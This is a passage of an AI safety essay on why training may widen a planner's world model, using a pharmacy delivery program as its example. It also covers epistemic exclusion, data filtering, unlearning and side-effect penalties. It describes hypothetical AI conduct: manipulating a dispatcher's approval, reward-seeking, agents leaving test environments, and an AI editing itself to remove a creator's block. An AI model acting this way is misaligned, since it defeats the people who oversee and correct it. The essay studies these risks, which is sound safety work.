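2. Outside games and puzzles, some variables that the designers left out of the task affect the results.
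3. A capable planner can detect that they do.
4. Therefore, as training goes on, the planner's model grows to include them.

If the planner can influence a variable it models, and changing that variable would raise the score, the planner will act to change it as well as predict it.

The theorems about world models can't prove any of this, because they assume a fixed set of variables. The argument depends on how much a planner gains from each extra variable and on what training actually selects.

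### What control is worth

A van averages 36 minutes if the program has no information about the northern bridge that day, and 32 if the program checks the bridge first. If the program could keep the bridge open, the van would always take the short route and need only 30 minutes. Checking the bridge therefore saves an average of 4 minutes, and controlling it would save 6.

Decision analysts call the second figure the *value of control*. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) quotes a definition by Shachter and Heckerman, who imagine a wizard who can set an uncertain variable however the decision maker likes. The value of control is the most that the decision maker should pay the wizard. Formally, a variable X has positive value of control if

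max_π E[U] < max_(π, g) E[U_g],

where π is the planner's policy, U is its score, and g is any rule for setting X.

The program can't open bridges, but it may be able to influence the dispatcher. In the earlier example, deliveries on an ambitious schedule average 30 minutes if she approves it and 60 if she sends it back. She always approves a cautious schedule, which averages 40. The table gives the best average the program can achieve.

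| Chance that she would reject an ambitious schedule | Program can't tell what she will decide | Program knows what she will decide | Program can secure her approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 36 | 32 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 35 | 30 |
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 30 |

If she rejects every ambitious schedule, the program can already predict her decision, so finding it out in advance wouldn't help. Changing her decision would still save 10 minutes. A planner can therefore have the most to gain from influencing a variable that it can already predict with certainty.

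### Testing for incentives with a diagram

*Agent Incentives* (Tom Everitt and colleagues, 2021) gives tests for such incentives. The tests use a *causal influence diagram*, in which arrows run from causes to effects and the planner's decision and score have their own nodes. In a diagram for the pharmacy, the decision is which schedule to submit. Arrows run from the schedule and the dispatcher's workload to her approval, and from the schedule, her approval and the bridge to the score. The colour of the vans has no arrows.

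| Could the best policy gain from... | Test | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| knowing X before deciding? | With X added to what the planner observes, X still carries information about the score that its decision and other observations don't | The bridge, her workload |
| having X set as it liked? | A path of arrows runs from X to the score, ignoring observations that are no use to the planner | The bridge, her workload, her approval |
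| influencing X through its decision? | A path of arrows runs from the decision through X to the score | Her approval |

The first test applies only to variables that the decision doesn't affect, so it excludes her approval, which comes after the program submits a schedule. The test also depends on what the planner already observes, so ice that matters only because it closes the bridge fails the test if the program can observe whether the bridge is closed.

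Observing one thing can also make another worth knowing. Suppose a football match and a burst water main can each jam a road, and the program detects a jam. If a main has burst, the road will stay blocked all day. Checking whether there is a match helps the program estimate whether a main has burst, so the match is worth knowing about even if it has no further effect on the deliveries.

The third test is for what Everitt and colleagues call an *instrumental control incentive*. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) informally describes it as covering what an agent is both interested in and able to control. The bridge fails this test because nothing in a schedule affects it. The dispatcher's workload also fails, unless long schedules take her longer to read. In that case the diagram needs an arrow from the schedule to her workload, and the program could gain by keeping her busy or by giving her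 less to do.

Everitt and colleagues proved that no test based on the diagram alone can do better than these. If a variable fails, the planner has no such incentive, whatever the numbers. Passing shows only that the incentive exists for some numbers, which may not include the pharmacy's. The tests can't show which of two incentives is stronger, and they cover only a single decision.

One of their examples suggests that hiding information from a planner can have the unwelcome effect of making other information more valuable to it. A university predicts applicants' grades from the high school they attended. Race influences which school a student attends, and the school influences the grade, so the best predictions vary with race, although knowing a student's race would not improve them. If the university removes the school from the inputs, the best predictions no longer respond to race, but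 knowing a student's race would now improve them. Similarly, if the pharmacy stopped showing its program the dispatcher's messages, any remaining clue to her workload would become more valuable, such as how long she took to open yesterday's schedule.

### What Yudkowsky, Ngo and Drexler expect

In 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo debated a larger version of this question, which was whether an AI could do groundbreaking science without also becoming able to outwit people.

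Yudkowsky thought that any system good at achieving difficult outcomes would rely on general machinery that would also work on people. Humans prove theorems with abilities that evolved for making stone tools and dealing with one another, so he expected skill in science to extend to manipulation. But human history is weak evidence for this, because evolution never selected people for proving theorems, so their ability to do so had to come from something else.

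Ngo pointed out in September 2021 that systems far less general than people had expected had succeeded at chess, Go, StarCraft and protein folding. He predicted that this trend would continue until after AI was superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of science. Yudkowsky replied that he could accept an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before any catastrophe, but not an AI designing nanomachines before one.

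*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, an online dialogue from January 2022, tries to explain Yudkowsky's view using an imagined list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Most of the top plans involve acquiring resources, often in ways that people wouldn't like. An AI that only writes plans for others to carry out would have the same problem, because "the hard part lives in the choosing of the plans".

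Ngo replied by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks, from winning a chess game to founding a billion-dollar company to taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure each time, yet it clearly fails for chess, and he was willing to grant it for the galaxy. He asked what makes curing cancer one of the dangerous tasks. One commenter suggested that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Ngo asked why the threshold should be that level of difficulty rather than half or ten times as much, and another commenter conceded that nobody knows where it is.

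What a planner models seems to depend more on how isolated it is than on how difficult its task is. One commenter imagined an AI that has to find the best plan for beating a grandmaster. It might advise its user to ask him how his trip to Madrid went. He would realize that the user knew about his affair there and would lose deliberately. An AI that can consider remarks as well as moves might find this plan, but a chess program that searches only moves never will, however strong it becomes.

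Ngo's own claim was about the *first* systems able to do a given task. He agreed that a system with more general goal-seeking abilities would do the task better. But he thought the task might be done very well without them, so selecting for good performance wouldn't necessarily produce them. He accepted that this reasoning would stop being useful once systems were general enough. In the pharmacy example, his argument qualifies the first premise. If a program can get 95% of orders to patients on time by modelling only roads, and the pharmacy is satisfied with that and stops training, the program may never learn about the dispatcher.

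In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the researcher Eric Drexler (2019) proposed instead that advanced AI could consist of many services performing particular tasks, with no need for a single general agent. He argued that optimizing a system strongly for a bounded task can constrain its abilities and sharpen its focus. That is a good reason to expect a delivery program to ignore the colour of the vans, but not to expect it to ignore the dispatcher, because modelling her helps with the deliveries.

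Drexler also argued that a system can know a great deal about the world and still keep to its task, as a translation service might, so his proposal doesn't depend on keeping the system ignorant. In the terms used here, he would limit steering scope and let model scope grow.

His treatment of advice suggests how. An AI rewarded for results has a reason to manipulate its client's decisions. Rewarding it for how well a course of action would turn out if the client chose it removes that reason. The pharmacy could score each schedule by the deliveries it would achieve if it ran, whether or not the dispatcher approved it. This would remove the arrow from her approval to the score, so her approval would fail the third test. Rewarding a recommender for predicted clicks works similarly.

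However, the program would also lose its reason to write schedules she would accept. A pharmacy losing customers might prefer a program that got its schedules approved. Drexler acknowledged that competition may favour systems whose messages are "perversely appealing".

### The circuit that became a radio

Selection for results can make a system depend on things outside its task even if the system has no model. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an example. Layzell wanted to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal, at 25,000 cycles a second. Engineers normally use capacitors to set the timing, but he supplied only ten transistors and a board of switches that could connect them in different ways. A computer program tried arrangements on the real hardware, scored the output and bred new arrangements from the best.

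Ten of the 20 runs produced a working oscillator. But some circuits scored highly without oscillating stably. They seem to have been amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory, and these signals stayed steady enough during each two-millisecond test to earn a good score. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. Layzell had not intended the board or the computers to be part of the circuit.

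Other circuits also depended on their surroundings. Some worked only while the oscilloscope that measured their output was plugged in, and some ran well until someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

This is good evidence that selection can exploit variables that nobody included in the task. It is weaker evidence about planners, because the circuits didn't predict anything. They depended on the computers' signals without representing them, so no one's model included the computers. The scoring also made the result more likely, because Layzell had to reward strong output even when it was only noise. Otherwise, evolution never got started.

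The circuits often stopped working when conditions changed. A planner that represented the computers could at least have predicted what would happen when someone switched them off. The pharmacy's program might likewise depend on a dispatcher it had never represented, doing well because she happens to approve schedules quickly on weekday mornings and failing on her day off.

Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because its programmer has to decide in advance which parts of the surroundings can affect the circuit. When Layzell simulated some of his working oscillators, including all the stray electrical effects he expected, the simulated versions failed to oscillate. A delivery program trained in a simulated town likewise could not learn to exploit anything the programmer had left out, but it might also do badly in the real town.

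### When training fails to widen a model

Training can only reinforce what a system sometimes does. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studied this with the *Price equation*, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes the average level of a trait. Reward takes the place of reproductive success, and a trait spreads according to its covariance with reward. For a habit that is either present or absent in an attempt,

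covariance = p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀),

where p is the share of attempts that show the habit, r₁ is their average reward, and r₀ is the average reward of the others.

Suppose the program sometimes checks the dispatcher's calendar before submitting a schedule, and scores 10 points more on average when it does. If it checks in half its attempts, the covariance between checking and score is 2.5. If it checks in one attempt in a hundred, the covariance is about 0.1, so the habit initially spreads about 25 times more slowly. If it never checks, the covariance is zero and the habit can't spread, no matter how much checking would help.

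The paper confirmed this pattern in a small simulated learner. Reward depended on the quality of the learner's actions, and the researchers varied a trait's correlation with that quality. Positively correlated traits became more common and negatively correlated ones became rarer, while traits that no action displayed did not change.

A habit can also spread because it accompanies something else that is rewarded. If attempts that tracked the dispatcher also happened to use better routes, training would reinforce the tracking even if it contributed nothing. So training can widen a model when the widening doesn't help, as well as fail to widen one when widening would help.

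Early habits can make a learner less likely to try useful alternatives. *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* (2026), which discusses reinforcement learning as a model of animal behaviour, explains that a learner can give too much weight to its first experiences and then persist with the beliefs it formed from them. Chess players show a similar tendency when they stop searching after finding a familiar checkmate. Reinforcement learning also tends to make a language model's attempts more alike. A delivery program that has learned to get good scores from road data may almost never try anything involving the dispatcher, so further training will have few such attempts to reinforce.

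A planner may leave out a variable it has identified as useful because modeling it takes too much computation. More computing power makes more variables worth including, but only if they affect the planner's decisions. A program that searches chess moves therefore has no reason to model anything beyond the game.

### What varied training favours

Suppose the pharmacy can run 1,000 practice mornings. If it runs them all in one town, the program can practise that town's shortcuts 1,000 times. If the pharmacy spreads them over 100 towns, the program gets only ten mornings to learn each town's shortcuts, but it can practise any habit that works everywhere on all 1,000. One such habit might be finding out who approves the schedules and what they tend to accept.

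In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research predicted that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training will favour strategies that work across environments. One example is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what will earn reward and does that. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces their framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

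*Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis from a simple mathematical model. Even if a system is initially very unlikely to reason about its reward, enough variety in training can make that reasoning dominant. The boundary where it becomes dominant is roughly a straight line on log-log axes, so each tenfold drop in the initial probability requires multiplying the variety by about the same factor.

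These results are about reward-seeking in general, and they support the widening argument only if modelling people is one of the strategies that work everywhere. For the pharmacy's program, that would require practice towns with dispatchers whose decisions affected the score.

The evidence from real language models is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported an experiment on versions of one OpenAI model from different stages of reinforcement learning. They taught each version that its grader preferred one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions sided more with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on a single model, and Olmo's training may have been shorter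 or less varied than the OpenAI model's. Still, the result suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model attend to whoever judges its work.

### Models that already know about dispatchers

Language models avoid much of the problem of things that training never covered, because they know about many subjects before they start learning a task. In the Price equation, p may therefore be above zero from the beginning. A language model that has read advice on approaching a busy boss might time a schedule for the dispatcher's lunch break in its first week, without discovering the idea by accident.

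*Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to use different strategies for different problems, drawing on strategies that were already in its original training data. Choosing among these strategies sometimes contributed more to the gains than improving any of them. If the same is true of planning, a model widens its scope mostly by learning to use knowledge it already has. For example, training would only need to make the model draw on what it knows about busy people when a schedule needs approval.

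This makes the third premise much more plausible for language models than for a network that starts with only road data. It also limits what the pharmacy can achieve by choosing a narrow task, which may determine how often the program uses its knowledge of dispatchers but won't remove that knowledge. Whether the program uses it to predict the dispatcher's decisions or to influence them depends on what the program can do and what earns reward. A program that can choose when to submit its schedules, and whose reward depends on her approval, could earn more reward by doing both.

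In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and reached outside systems. The disclosures don't by themselves establish that these planners looked beyond their task because it improved their results, though they may have. *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that OpenAI's incident happened during a test of hacking ability, for which the company had reduced some of the models' usual restrictions. Computer networks were therefore already part of the task. *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices* (Sam, 2026) reports that some people blame careless security and testing, while others think the models are close to escaping their developers' control. Researchers could test the widening explanation more directly by giving an ordinary task that didn't involve hacking to versions of one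 model from different stages of training, and comparing how often each version went outside the task.

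## Attempts to forbid a planner from modelling something

If pursuing better results tends to widen a planner's model, developers who want a narrow one could forbid the planner to model some subjects. *Epistemic exclusion* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes a hypothetical restriction of this kind. An AI with an epistemic exclusion doesn't model a chosen part of reality, or models it only in a restricted way that limits how accurate its predictions can be. The pharmacy could keep the dispatcher out of its program's model, or let the program represent her as someone who rejects one ambitious schedule in five, with no variables for when or why.

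### The basement and the number 333

Yudkowsky asks how to build an AI that is very good at predicting everything in the world except what is in your basement. This is hard because most facts are linked to many others. A freezer in the basement raises your electricity bill, so an AI rewarded for predicting the bill would benefit from inferring that the freezer is there. Yudkowsky expects that many simple bans on modelling the basement would lead the AI to build something that isn't technically a model of it but plays the same role.

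He also imagines a very good mathematician that never learns whether 333 is prime. Hiding this one fact could mean disabling pieces of ordinary arithmetic. The mathematician might have to avoid using a check called casting out nines on 333, because the check starts by adding up the digits, and their sum of 9 shows that 333 is divisible by 9 and isn't prime. It might also have to avoid multiplying 3 by (100 + 10 + 1).

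A ban on modelling the dispatcher could fail the same way as a ban on modelling the basement, because the program still has to predict when the vans will leave. It might learn a hidden number that is high on Mondays and just before lunch, rises when schedules are long, and predicts late departures. Nothing in the program is labelled as the dispatcher, but the number tracks her workload, and the program can use it to choose when to submit a schedule.

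Yudkowsky adds that most practical exclusions could be imperfect and still good enough. The pharmacy doesn't need both complete ignorance of the dispatcher and the best possible predictions about everything else. In the earlier example, predicting each of her decisions saved an average of 4 minutes compared with knowing only how often she rejected ambitious schedules. The pharmacy might accept that delay, but if training still rewards faster deliveries, the exclusion has to hold even though getting around it would save those 4 minutes.

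### An AI that doesn't model minds

*Behaviorist genie*, an Arbital article on AI safety, applies epistemic exclusion to minds. A "genie" here is an advanced AI that carries out limited tasks for its user. A behaviorist genie could understand materials and machines in depth, but could model minds only in a few approved, simple ways. The article compares it to the behaviorist psychologists who followed B. F. Skinner, when scientists looked down on discussing what goes on inside people's heads.

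Such an AI would be less able to deceive or manipulate its programmers, or to redesign itself. It would also be less likely to commit *mindcrime*, which means simulating people in so much detail that the simulations are conscious and can suffer. It wouldn't model hostile superintelligences elsewhere in the universe, which might otherwise influence its actions.

To build a planner that doesn't model people, developers would need a reliable way to detect when it was modelling a person, even as part of modelling something that people only partly affect. For an AI planning deliveries to patients in a town, that includes the traffic, the road works and how long a patient takes to answer the door. Excluding distant alien civilizations might be easier, because no aliens are visible and leaving them out shouldn't disturb the rest of the AI's model. Developers could instead approve each new subject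 by hand, but according to Arbital, an AI might try to open a new area of human modelling every second.

The article itself calls the restriction very severe. Building a behaviorist genie would still require solving most other safety problems, and the restriction would rule out some obvious ways of teaching it what people value.

In a comment on the page, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano doubts that the idea is worth pursuing yet. He would be shocked if people gave up so much usefulness for safety, which he thinks would require extraordinary coordination and the failure of every reasonable alternative. He also doubts that the restriction makes the problem much easier. He considers it "a super scary bug" if an AI seems under control until it starts thinking about people, and he expects the underlying fault to cause trouble in some other way.

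The usefulness objection is strong for a general assistant, which would be nearly useless without understanding people, but much weaker for a program that would lose 4 minutes per delivery. The other objection is a good reason not to rely on an exclusion alone, but it doesn't show that an exclusion is worthless, because developers may not know whether their system has such a fault.

### Why human models weaken oversight

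Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, explain how leaving people out of the model could help developers who are unsure of their system. They imagine an AI that designs a city's transit system. People check whether the design looks good before building it. If the AI knows about transit but not about people, a design that looks good probably is good. If it also models what people approve of, the design may look good because the AI has fitted it to their judgement. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the material, which makes a high score weaker evidence of what the student knows.

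The dispatcher's approval is a check of this kind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the program's schedules are good, and that she approves 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. An approved schedule is then good 82% of the time. Now suppose the program learns to submit bad schedules when she is too busy to read them, and she approves 80% of those, though she works as carefully as before. An approved schedule is then good only 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% for all schedules.

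Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that a milder version of this problem remains without human models. Developers who keep rejecting designs and fixing the system until they like the result also select for designs that fool them. But Kumar and Garrabrant think this selection pressure is much weaker than when the AI itself searches for what people will approve.

They also worry about programming errors. The same error seems more dangerous to them in a system that models people than in one that doesn't, because an accurate model of people is already close to a tool for manipulation. This partly answers Christiano, since excluding models of people would limit the damage from an undetected error.

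Kumar and Garrabrant don't consider their case decisive, and they list several difficulties. A transit system is for people, so it is hard even to specify the task without modelling them. Even an abstract puzzle contains some information about its designer. They suggest that an AI trained in computer-generated environments would be less likely to develop human models than one trained on text and video that people made. The pharmacy would lose this advantage if it built its program on a language model.

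An exclusion might also not last. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* argues that a sufficiently capable AI would have reason to remove one. In its example, an AI's creators have blocked it from thinking about distant superintelligences. The AI notices the block after reading a science fiction story about a bandit who may be signalling from outside Earth. The block looks like a well-meant precaution, but the AI can't rule out that alien superintelligences planted it and are posing as its creators, so it removes the block to serve its real creators.

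The essay acknowledges that it describes a single scenario and that there are obvious objections to generalizing from it. The AI in the scenario must be able to notice the block and edit itself, and the pharmacy's delivery program may be able to do neither. But if the delivery program keeps losing time to rejections it can't explain, its training favours any change that gets around the exclusion, whether or not the program notices it.

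### Keeping a subject out of the training data

The experiments closest to an epistemic exclusion involve language models, and most aim to prevent misuse. Some developers remove a subject from the text before training, which is simplest when the subject has a clear boundary. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model trained only on text from before its cutoff date. The researchers tested it and similar models on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 and found that the cutoffs generally held.

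Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to train models that were capable in biology but not medicine. They removed individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents, because useful and unwanted text often appear together. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored at about chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with only a slight loss in biology and none in more distant subjects. A model trained on unfiltered text needed only a 7,000th of the computing power to predict medical text equally well, compared with about a 30th when the filter removed whole documents.

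The filtered models could still recognize medical text despite having little medical knowledge. Using the models' internal activity, the researchers could distinguish medical text from other text almost as well as with an unfiltered model, though they had trouble distinguishing one branch of medicine from another. This is close to the restricted model Yudkowsky describes, which lets an AI identify a subject but say little that is accurate about it.

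Rathi and Radford warn that larger models might learn a forbidden subject from the few examples a filter misses. They recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, learned basic French from scattered phrases in English documents.

A model may also infer a fact that its training text never states. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers trained GPT-3.5 on the distances between places with names such as "City 50337" and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. No document identified the places, but the model could state that City 50337 was Paris and answer questions about its country and food. As in the basement problem, the surrounding information revealed what the text left out. The ability was unreliable, especially when smaller models had to learn complicated patterns, but these models are old by the standards of late 2026.

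Filtering training data also doesn't prevent a model from using what it reads later. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text on potentially dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their strongest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. On the harder of two tests of the subject, the filtered models scored no better than chance, and their unrelated abilities didn't suffer. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on relevant text. But when given a passage containing the answer, they used it well. A delivery program would likewise get information about its dispatcher every morning, because it would see which schedules the dispatcher accepted and rejected.

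There is some dispute about why relearning is slow. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the missing information need not be the cause, and that the remaining data can still support the excluded task.

### Removing knowledge after training

Retraining a large model is expensive, so other researchers try to delete knowledge from a finished one, which they call *unlearning*. This often only hides the knowledge. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained models on some of the facts targeted for deletion. This restored 88% of the original accuracy on other targeted facts, which nobody could have guessed from the first set. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), even training on separate, harmless text can restore deleted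 material.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) compared filtering and unlearning as ways to remove knowledge of biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. After unlearning, the model needed 13 million tokens of biology text to predict the subject as well as an ordinary model. A model trained without the biology articles needed 85 million. Removing the medicine, chemistry and environmental science articles as well raised this only to 92 million.

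Their own method also required 92 million. It reserves part of the network for biology during training, allows articles labelled as biology to change only that part, and then sets it to zero. Unlabelled biology articles also tend to change mainly the reserved part, so the method tolerates labelling mistakes better than a filter does. The pharmacy might try something similar with a part of its program reserved for people, but every late departure would be about both the dispatcher and the vans.

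Even when a fact has truly been deleted, a model may be able to infer it from facts it retains. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that has lost the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano but retains the facts that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. They found that the usual tests overestimate forgetting because those tests check only for the deleted fact.

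Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, measured how much else must be deleted to make a model forget a fact. They chose 100 facts from the Harry Potter books that two models knew, such as that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, which follows from their having the same parents. They tried deleting each fact alone, with every supporting fact they had found, and with a small selection of supporting facts that broke every chain of reasoning leading to it. The table gives results for one of their five deletion methods. A score of 0 means the supporting chains are as strong as before, and 1 means they are all broken.

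| What the researchers deleted | Gemma 4: chains broken | Gemma 4: neighbouring answers unchanged | Qwen 3.5: chains broken | Qwen 3.5: neighbouring answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fact alone | 0.39 | 93% | 0.56 | 95% |
| The fact and a small selection | 0.58 | 84% | 0.88 | 89% |
| The fact and all its known supports | 1.00 | 20% | 0.95 | 61% |

With two of the other methods, deleting all the supporting facts from Gemma changed every neighbouring answer and reduced its score on a general reasoning test to zero. The chain score measures only how much the supporting facts have weakened, not how often a model would work out the missing fact.

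*What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) reports that how closely a fact is connected to a model's other knowledge helps predict whether it will leak after unlearning. The dispatcher would be a difficult case because the pharmacy might have to delete the departure times to stop the program from inferring her habits, and the program needs those times to plan deliveries.

### Effects that the model leaves out

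An exclusion that works perfectly limits what the planner represents, and so what it can deliberately steer, but not what its actions change. If the pharmacy starts a night service and its program has no variable for noise, the program will send all six vans past the hospital whenever that road is fastest. The vans will wake the patients, an effect the program was not aiming for and could not predict.

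Developers can try to prevent this with a *side-effect penalty*, which subtracts points for changing things outside the task. A simple version scores a plan a as

R(a) − λ · |x(a) − x(a₀)|,

where R is the ordinary score, x measures the side effect, a₀ is a baseline such as the usual route, and λ sets how much the side effect counts. Suppose the hospital road saves each van 2 minutes, or 12 in total, and adds six noisy trips past the wards. If each trip counts as 3 minutes, the penalty is 18 and the program takes the other road. If each counts as 1 minute, the penalty is only 6 and the vans still pass the hospital.

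To calculate the penalty, the program must predict x for each plan, so it needs a variable for noise. Without that variable, the penalty is zero for every plan, however large λ is. The program also chooses routes partly to keep the noise down, which brings noise into its steering scope.

Adding the dispatcher to the program's model is risky in a way that adding noise is not. To penalize the program for influencing her, the pharmacy would need predictions of what she would decide if a schedule arrived at nine and if it arrived at noon. If the program made these predictions itself, it would have the model it needed to get around her, and only the penalty would stop it. Kumar and Garrabrant mention that the sign of such a penalty could be flipped by mistake, in which case the program would earn points for changing her decisions.

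The planner doesn't always have to do the modelling. The pharmacy's staff could consider the noise themselves and ban vans from the hospital road between ten at night and six in the morning. The planner would then need to know only the street and the time. This works well for effects that somebody has foreseen. The pharmacy could also have a separate program estimate the noise and report only the penalty. But a planner that learned from those penalties would learn what raised them, and might build its own substitute for the noise variable, much as Yudkowsky expects with the basement.

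Another proposal, *attainable utility preservation*, penalizes a planner for changing how well it could achieve a range of other goals, so designers don't have to list side effects. It would penalize breaking a van, because the planner could do less afterwards. It might not penalize waking a ward full of patients, because the vans could do just as much the next day, and none of the planner's other goals could refer to noise unless its model already included noise.
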